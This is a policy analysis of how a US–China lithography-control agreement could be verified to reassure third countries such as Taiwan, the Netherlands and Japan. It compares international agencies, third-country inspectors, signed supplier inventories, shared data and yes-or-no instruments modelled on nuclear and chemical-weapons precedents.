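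Taiwan's harder problem is getting answers from others. It lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and most international bodies exclude it. It also doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, coordinate controls on technology with military uses. If a lithography regime reported to a UN body, Taiwan would have to get the results from someone else.

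Taiwan's disputed status has not prevented nuclear inspections there. An agreement between the IAEA, the United States and the government in Taipei, known as INFCIRC/158, took effect in December 1971, the same month the IAEA's Board recognised Beijing as the only representative of China. Together with an earlier agreement, it has let IAEA inspectors keep visiting Taiwanese nuclear plants ever since. The agency treats its dealings with Taipei as non-governmental and calls the place "Taiwan, China". Taiwan has also accepted the measures of the Additional Protocol, and for years the IAEA has given it the higher of its two grades.

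Inspection alone did not stop Taiwan's secret work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. The programme ended in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States and Washington made Taipei shut down its research reactor. Washington could force the shutdown because Taiwan relied on the United States for protection.

This arrangement is an encouraging precedent for access, because it shows that foreign inspectors can work in Taiwan for more than fifty years without anyone settling Taiwan's status, at least when Beijing benefits from the inspections. It is much less encouraging for a Taiwan that wants assurance about other countries. Taiwan has no vote at the IAEA and cannot sit on the Board, so it has no formal right to question evidence about anyone else, even though it supplies evidence about itself. If a lithography regime copied INFCIRC/158,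 inspectors might count every machine in Hsinchu while Taipei learned nothing about those in Shanghai beyond the published report.

Taiwan would also need evidence about the terms of the bargain, which counting machines cannot provide. It would want to see the whole agreement, including any side letters, and would want American officials to say on the record that they had made no promises about the island, though it would still be relying on their word.

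### Other governments

Some other countries have records too. German companies make the mirrors and lasers for ASML's EUV machines, so the German government could ask them how many sets they had delivered and compare the answer with ASML's count. Singapore and Malaysia, which host chip plants and equipment warehouses, might notice second-hand machines passing through their ports.

India, Brazil and Indonesia have much less information to judge by. They would probably ask whether the limits bound both powers equally, and whether inspectors had looked for hidden machines or only visited declared ones. They might also ask what happened to machines that a party gave up. A DUV machine removed from a Chinese fab could still print chips in a third country for an owner the agreement did not cover.

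These governments would welcome evidence from the Netherlands or Japan, but Beijing might say that it came from Washington. When the Dutch widened their DUV controls in September 2024, the Chinese commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries into such measures, according to Reuters. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, quotes a Chinese trade researcher who complains that Washington demands information as well as new rules from its allies. If Beijing shares that view, it would suspect a Dutch inspector in a Shanghai fab of passing information to US intelligence.

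The suspicion has some basis. Stan writes that the Dutch have mostly given in to American pressure on ASML since 2023. The MATCH Act would further justify the suspicion, because Dutch engineers would need licences to service listed fabs, under rules that had to match Washington's in practice.

The November dispute is evidence against this, because the Dutch government publicly contradicted its most important ally, at some risk. Ma reports that a day earlier the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers had issued a declaration reaffirming their own dialogue on export controls. Beijing might accept Dutch technicians more readily than American ones, particularly if the Dutch worked beside colleagues from countries not allied with the United States. Japanese inspectors would have a harder time gaining acceptance, given the measures China took against Japan in 2026.

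In the table below, the Dutch objections to American pressure and Japan's complaint about Chinese trade measures are on the public record. The other worries are inferences.

| Country | Main worry | Own evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Washington dictates Dutch export policy or uses findings to justify new controls | ASML's sales, installation, servicing and parts records | Chinese-built machines, resold DUV machines, what each machine prints |
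| Japan | A deal that leaves a military threat nearby, and Chinese retaliation against its companies | Nikon and Canon sales records, Tokyo Electron and Gigaphoton records | Fabs where Japanese firms have no staff, American compliance |
| South Korea | Inspectors pass memory-chip secrets to Chinese or American rivals | Samsung's and SK Hynix's own machines in Korea, China and the United States | Chinese-owned fabs, what inspectors copied |
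| Taiwan | Washington and Beijing make a deal over its head | TSMC's machines, investigations of Chinese recruitment | The full terms of the deal, Chinese fabs, a right to question the findings |
| Most other states | Limits that bind only on paper | Little or none | Almost everything beyond the published report |

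## Which outside checks could be added, and what would each settle?

The Dutch know where ASML sent its machines, and Samsung knows what its plant in Xi'an produces, but no outsider could check a whole lithography regime alone. Outsiders could get help from an international agency, a treaty clause that sets conditions for accepting the two powers' findings, or seats on the inspection teams. They could also use suppliers' inventories, data shared with every member, or instruments that show only a yes-or-no result. These designs help with different doubts: American and Chinese inspectors may miss a violation, their governments may suppress one, and some machines may be in buildings inspectors never enter.

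There is a good case for using more than one outside check. Patricia Lewis, in *Verification, Compliance, and Enforcement*, argues that without shared verification, a few national intelligence agencies would decide who was complying. She blames excessive trust in such agencies for the Iraq war of 2003. She wants as many independent sources of information as possible, and warns against "false triangulation", in which sources that share the same evidence seem to confirm each other.

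### An agency with its own instruments

An international agency for chipmaking equipment could work beside American and Chinese inspectors as the IAEA works beside ABACC and Euratom. Its staff would come from many countries, visit declared machines with their own counters and seals, and publish a conclusion about each party. Neither Washington nor Beijing could suppress what the agency found itself. Outsiders would not see the measurements, but they would learn when the agency could not verify something.

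The agency would not have to visit every machine. Nuclear inspectors plan random samples with an approximate formula:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of declared machines, D the number in violation, β the chance the agency will accept of missing all of them, and n the number it must check. Suppose China declares 400 immersion machines and 12 are secretly used to print AI chips. If the agency accepts a 5 percent chance of missing all 12, it must check about 88 machines. That assumes that checking a machine in violation always exposes the violation. If it does so only half the time, the number doubles to about 177. If only four machines were in violation, the agency would need about 210 checks, even if checking any of the four always exposed the violation. These numbers are manageable because one fab can hold dozens of machines.

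Inspecting a sample of declared machines would not reveal undeclared ones. To find those, the agency would need a right to enter other buildings, like the one the IAEA has under the Additional Protocol. Its inspectors would also learn how fast a fab works, which tools it combines and perhaps how many of its chips fail. Washington might have to admit citizens of countries friendly to China to TSMC's plant in Arizona, and Beijing might have to admit citizens of countries friendly to the United States to SMIC's plants. Both governments would also lose the power to settle awkward findings between themselves.

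### Verification bodies in AI proposals

Proposals for AI treaties have paid much more attention to how the United States and China could satisfy each other than to how they could reassure other countries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the two governments could verify a bilateral agreement. In their scheme, inspectors first locate AI chips by monitoring fabs or counting chips in data centres, then use cameras or tamper-resistant circuits to check that the chips stay where they should. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips.

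They define a verification mechanism as something that gives "one party greater confidence" in another's compliance, a definition that doesn't include reassuring governments outside the agreement. They also note that export controls make monitoring easier by reducing the number of governments that have to take part. But this leaves more governments dependent on what the participants tell them.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, provide a full draft treaty. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. Their treaty would limit the training of AI models and require monitoring of chip production. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would coordinate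 inspections.

The technical body would have little independence. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its first members, and each could veto the body's decisions. The council would also appoint the director-general and could recall them. Sales of lithography machines between members would need the council's unanimous approval, and sales to non-members would normally be refused.

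The veto would most weaken the search for hidden sites. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The commentary compares the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board has 35 members and none has a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

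Washington and Beijing would receive everything the technical body collected, unfiltered. Other members could raise concerns, and the council would give them whatever information it considered appropriate. The director-general could release details to members or the public to reduce the risk of human extinction, but would still answer to the two powers. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve a change. Speed may matter when a training limit has to be lowered, but it does not explain why two governments should control who sees the inspection results.

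The draft addresses other governments' fear of secret AI projects mainly by inviting them to join. It treats those that stay out chiefly as countries to deny equipment to, monitor and, as a last resort, act against, possibly by force. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect there. This would give Taipei no say in findings about anyone else.

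### Accepting bilateral findings on conditions

A smaller agency could leave most visits to American and Chinese inspectors and check how well they did the job. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause for this. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects members' chemical weapons stores and watches the weapons' destruction. Under Article IV(13) of the convention, which the OPCW publishes, its Executive Council must limit this work to complementary measures where members already inspect each other, if the council considers that:

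1. The verification rules of their agreement are consistent with those of the convention.
2. The way they carry out the agreement gives sufficient assurance that they are complying with the convention.
3. They keep the OPCW fully informed about their verification activities.

Article IV(14) then gives the OPCW the right to monitor how the countries in the agreement carry it out. Those countries must still declare their weapons to the OPCW, so it has its own list to compare with the inspectors' findings. OPCW members share the cost of the complementary checks according to the United Nations scale, whereas an inspected country normally pays for verification itself. Article V has the same provisions for factories that made chemical weapons.

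The first condition prevents two governments from agreeing on softer rules, and the second lets others judge the results. The third would matter most for a lithography regime. If "fully informed" meant that the agency received the inspectors' original notes, suppressing a finding would be much harder. If it meant only a summary that Washington and Beijing had approved, outsiders would gain almost nothing. The right to monitor would help the agency find out whether it was getting the original notes or an approved summary.

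The convention's negotiators had in mind a 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy most of their chemical weapons and inspect each other's work. That agreement never took effect, so the OPCW had to inspect the destruction in both countries itself. A lithography agency that hired only enough staff to supplement bilateral inspections would have too few people to take over if Washington and Beijing stopped inspecting each other.

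This design would put fewer foreigners in fabs than a full agency, but more people would see the inspection files. It would not find hidden machines, and it would catch violations that inspectors had missed only where the agency made its own visits. Washington might worry that the files would reveal what its intelligence services already knew, and neither power would like other governments judging its inspectors' work. The agency would also need a wider treaty to enforce, because a bilateral lithography agreement would give the United States and China no obligations to other countries. The United States and Russia, by contrast, had promised every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that they would destroy their chemical weapons.

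### Inspectors from third countries

An engineer from Brazil or the Netherlands could join an American team in China as a full member or as an observer. A full member would help write the findings and could refuse to sign a report that found no violations, while an observer would only watch and report home. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country that requests a challenge inspection send an observer if the inspected country agrees, and the final report must record any refusal to admit one.

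Third-country inspectors would not have to attend every visit. Suppose they joined a randomly chosen quarter of them, and a fab had a violation that any competent inspector would notice. Over eight visits, the chance that an outsider was present at least once would be

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90 percent

The two governments could still suppress a violation that lasted for only one visit. They could suppress violations much more easily if they knew in advance which visits outsiders would attend, so the draw would have to take place shortly beforehand.

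Lewis suggests pairing nuclear powers with countries that have no nuclear weapons, such as the United States with Australia and China with Indonesia, to develop inspection methods together. Britain and Norway had already begun such work. In a 2009 exercise, they swapped roles, and Norway played the nuclear power so that no real secrets were at risk. American and Chinese officials could practise in the same way with third-country engineers at an old fab.

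Inspectors who are both neutral and competent would be hard to find. Most engineers who could spot a suspicious change to a lithography machine have worked for ASML, a Japanese toolmaker or a large chip company, and their former employers would benefit from what they saw. Indonesia, for example, has no leading chipmaker that would benefit, but its inspectors would need years of training. Washington could also object to inspectors from a country that depended on Chinese trade, and Beijing might distrust Dutch ones. Either government would find a mixed team harder to dismiss, but the team would still see only the sites scheduled for inspection.

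### Signed inventories from suppliers

ASML, Nikon and Canon could each keep a digitally signed list of the machines they had sold, with each machine's serial number, last known building and latest service visit. The signature would show who issued the list and whether anyone had altered it since, but not whether the list was accurate when issued. If a machine appeared on a supplier's list but not in a Chinese or American declaration, somebody would have to explain the difference.

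Fabs would object if suppliers published lists of the fabs' equipment. Each supplier could instead publish a hash, a short string computed from the whole list that changes if anyone edits an entry. If the supplier hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, it can later reveal a single entry and prove that the entry was on the original list. For a list of 400 machines, the proof needs only nine other hashes, because nine rounds of pairing can cover up to 512 entries. Each entry should include a random number so that nobody can work out its contents by guessing. ASML could then reveal the record of a disputed machine without exposing its other customers, and show that it wrote the record before the dispute began.

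Suppliers could start doing this without a US–China agreement, though either government could obstruct them. Beijing could forbid fabs to tell ASML when they moved a machine, and Washington could cut off the servicing that keeps the lists up to date. An inventory would help outsiders trace missing foreign-built machines and make a discrepancy harder to suppress. It would not show what a machine was printing. Chinese toolmakers could sign lists too, but outsiders would have little to compare them with.

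### The same data for every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization shares its evidence much more freely than the IAEA does. Its roughly 300 monitoring stations around the world record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. Its data centre in Vienna sends member governments the raw data as well as its own analysis. Governments judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test, so a small country can ask its own seismologists to examine the data. The system operates even though the 1996 treaty has not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

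A lithography regime could send all its members the daily readings from exposure counters and electronic seals. If fifty governments received an odd reading at the same moment, the United States and China could hardly suppress it, and someone might notice a pattern that the inspectors had missed. The transmission would have to be automatic so that neither country could edit the data first.

The comparison with nuclear test monitoring fails for hidden machines, because shock waves from a nuclear test cross borders, while an exposure counter records exposures only on the machine it is attached to.

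Chipmakers would also have good reason to object. Suppose a fab's counters recorded 48 million exposures in a month. A competitor might know that each wafer needs about 100 exposures per pass and makes about 40 passes through the immersion machines. It could then work out the fab's output:

48,000,000 / (100 × 40) = 12,000 wafers

The regime could protect the fab by delaying the figures for six months or by combining them with those of other fabs, but then outsiders would find misuse later or not at all. Washington might also worry that rivals could use the data to estimate its supply of AI chips, and Beijing would have the same concern. Taiwan does not belong to the test-ban organisation, so it would receive nothing from a body that copied that organisation's membership rules.

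### Yes-or-no instruments and the Trilateral Initiative

Some evidence is so sensitive that a government will not let any foreigner see it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem for six years in the Trilateral Initiative, launched on 17 September 1996, according to the Acronym Institute. Both countries had plutonium and highly enriched uranium that their weapons programmes no longer needed. They wanted to put this material under permanent IAEA monitoring to assure other governments that it would never return to weapons. The United States had already placed 12 tonnes of such material under a voluntary arrangement in 1993, but could withdraw it at any time.

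Much of the surplus still had classified properties, and some of it was still in weapon parts. An inspector who measured it by the usual methods might learn how to design a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help anyone do that. Its owners could have processed the material into unclassified forms first, but Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that decades might then pass before the IAEA could verify it.

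Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes four options the three parties had for how much to verify. The IAEA could accept only material without secret properties, or accept material in secret forms without establishing whether it came from warheads. It could also go further and confirm that an object was a warhead or a particular part of one, or follow warheads from the point where crews removed them from missiles. The parties chose the second option, which they considered difficult but achievable. A successful test would therefore have shown that weapons-grade plutonium was under monitoring, but not that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

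The experts considered every measurement method they could find and concluded that all of them might reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore placed the detectors and a computer behind an "information barrier", which let out only the result. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions the system had to answer:

1. Is there plutonium in the container?
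2. Is it weapons-grade plutonium?
3. Does its mass exceed the threshold for this facility?

The system used gamma rays to answer the first two questions, because different forms of plutonium emit them at different energies. A sample had to contain at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 to pass as weapons-grade. The computer worked out the mass from the gamma-ray data and a neutron count. Inspectors saw a green light for yes and a red one for no, and the system disabled itself if anyone opened it. The initiative ended before the experts had developed an equivalent for uranium.

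An inspector who sees a green light still has to trust the box that shows it. The host must be sure that the box does not leak secrets, and the IAEA must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green. These needs conflict because, if the IAEA supplied the box, the host would examine it by methods it would not disclose, and the IAEA would have to wonder what the host had changed. Mayhew adds that a dissatisfied host might never return the box or explain what was wrong. In 2001 Shea expected each country to manufacture the instruments for use on its own territory, and he called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task.

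As a partial solution, the contracts for the first system included plutonium reference samples that would pass or fail each test, so an inspector could check that the box gave the right answers. This would expose a box that always showed green, but perhaps not one that somebody could later switch to a cheating mode. The working group decided that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could prove this would work.

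By November 2001 Washington and Moscow were close to agreeing on a model treaty with the IAEA that would have made inspections compulsory and the submission of material irreversible. They had also largely settled arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. But the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and a separate US–Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium had already taken up some political attention. In September 2002 the two governments declared the study complete. Shea later wrote in a conference abstract that the new administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The governments never negotiated the agreements that would have put the study into practice.

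VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a Vienna seminar with Shea and the IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood, lists authentication among the unresolved issues. The working group's final report was therefore too generous in finding "no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from verifying the material. The parties also had not agreed on who would pay (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year) or when monitoring could end. American and Russian scientists kept working on the system and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it. Mayhew thinks the parties could have solved these problems with more time, and that the main obstacle was political. He recommends continuing technical work when governments are not interested, so that the equipment is ready if they change their minds.

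For lithography, a box might show a red light if a machine had exposed more wafers than its limit since the last visit, or had used a mask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern) that was not registered. No government or company has announced such an instrument. A Japanese or Brazilian observer could stand beside the American inspector and see the same light, so neither the US nor China could suppress a red one. The box could also expose violations that inspectors would miss because a fab refused to show them its logs.

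Even yes-or-no answers could reveal a fab's output if inspectors could choose a new threshold for each question. They could first ask whether output was above half its maximum, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Ten answers would locate the figure to within about a thousandth of the range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The thresholds would therefore have to stay fixed, as they did for each facility in the Trilateral Initiative.

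Checking lithography would be harder than checking plutonium. The plutonium detectors measured radiation directly, but a box that read a machine's logs would depend on data that the fab could falsify, so it might need its own sensor to count laser pulses. AI chips also have no agreed definition like the one physicists have for weapons-grade plutonium. If the box looked for unusually large dies, a designer could evade it by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Washington and Beijing might also reject any box they had not built themselves, because each would suspect the other of hiding a transmitter inside.

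### Demands for equal treatment

If one group gets lighter inspection, others ask for it too. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after seeking assurances that the IAEA would treat it no less favourably than Euratom's members. Its 1977 agreement with the IAEA gave its national inspectorate a role similar to Euratom's. Euratom's inspectors at least came from several countries, whereas Japan was inspecting itself.

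Argentina and Brazil later secured a similar guarantee in Article 2 of ABACC's protocol. The problem came up again in the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea's 2001 report, its negotiators wanted a new kind of agreement partly because amending the existing ones might look like a special benefit for nuclear powers, when other countries had to let the IAEA take samples and measure everything.

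A lithography regime would face demands for equal treatment early. If Intel had to give only yes-or-no answers about its fabs in the United States, SMIC would want the same terms, and so would Samsung and TSMC if the regime reached Korea and Taiwan. India might later ask to have its fabs inspected by a partner of its choice, as American and Chinese fabs would be. Each request would be fair, but together they could leave an outside agency with very little to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better by offering lighter inspection to any group of members that meets its three conditions. Equal treatment can also help outsiders. If China let a Brazilian engineer into a fab in Shanghai, the United States would find it harder to keep one out of a fab in Arizona.

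### The six designs compared

| Design | Who checks | What outsiders receive | Doubts it reduces | Secrets at risk | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | The agency's own inspectors | A conclusion about each country | Missed violations, suppressed findings, and hidden machines if it can enter undeclared sites | Production methods and output | Foreigners in fabs, less control over findings |
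| Conditional acceptance | American and Chinese inspectors, monitored by an agency | The agency's judgement of their work | Suppressed findings | Inspection files | Other governments grade the two powers |
| Third-country inspectors | Engineers on joint teams | A report that their own nationals have signed or witnessed | Suppressed findings, some missed violations | Whatever the team sees | Possible spying for the rival power |
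| Suppliers' inventories | Toolmakers | A hash, then single records in a dispute | Missing foreign-built machines, suppressed discrepancies | Customers' equipment | Suppliers favour their own governments or customers |
| Shared data | Analysts in every member state | Counter and seal readings | Suppressed findings, some missed violations | Fab output | Competitors can estimate production |
| Yes-or-no instruments | Inspectors and observers at the machine | A green or red light | Violations that trade secrecy would hide | Very little if thresholds stay fixed | Hidden transmitters, rigged answers |

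### One disputed machine

Suppose American inspectors in Wuhan find a broken seal on the exposure counter of an immersion machine, and the counter recorded nothing for 20 days. The fab says a repair crew cut the seal while replacing a laser module. The Americans suspect the machine was printing AI chips. In a purely bilateral regime, a joint commission would settle the matter in private. If the regime combined several of the designs, the dispute might go as follows.

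1. The inspectors send their original notes to an outside agency within two days. Washington and Beijing accepted this condition when the agency agreed to rely on their inspections, so neither can quietly drop the case.

2. The agency estimates how much is at stake. If the machine can handle about 22,000 wafers of the 7-nanometre class a year, it could have processed about 1,200 in 20 days. At 12 working dies per wafer, that would be roughly 14,500 AI dies, or less than 1 percent of what Huawei wanted in 2026. One such gap would not matter much, but the same gap at fifty machines would.

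3. ASML opens its record for that serial number, and the laser's supplier says whether it delivered a module that month. A delivery would support the fab's story, though it would not show that the machine stood idle for all 20 days. The lack of a delivery would weaken the story but not disprove it, because the fab might have had a spare.

4. The agency sends a Dutch and an Indonesian engineer to join the American team. They confirm the machine's identity and turn to the coater/developer beside it, which keeps its own log. A yes-or-no instrument reads that log and answers whether more than 50 wafers went through during the gap. (A crew would need to run some test wafers after a repair, so the threshold should not be zero.) The engineers first try the instrument on two sample logs, one that should pass and one that should fail.

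5. The agency sends every member the result on the same day. If the answer is no, it reports that it found no sign of production during the gap. If the answer is yes, the fab has to explain what it was making. If someone has erased the log, the agency reports that it could not verify 20 days of operation at one machine, with a possible output of 1,200 wafers.

The fab could have falsified the coater/developer's log as well, so the Americans might still disagree with a favourable result. But they would have to say why, and other governments could compare the Americans' account with that of the Dutch and Indonesian engineers. The agency could not tell those governments whether the fab's owner had another machine in an undeclared building across the city. To find out, it would need the right to go there without needing Beijing's vote.
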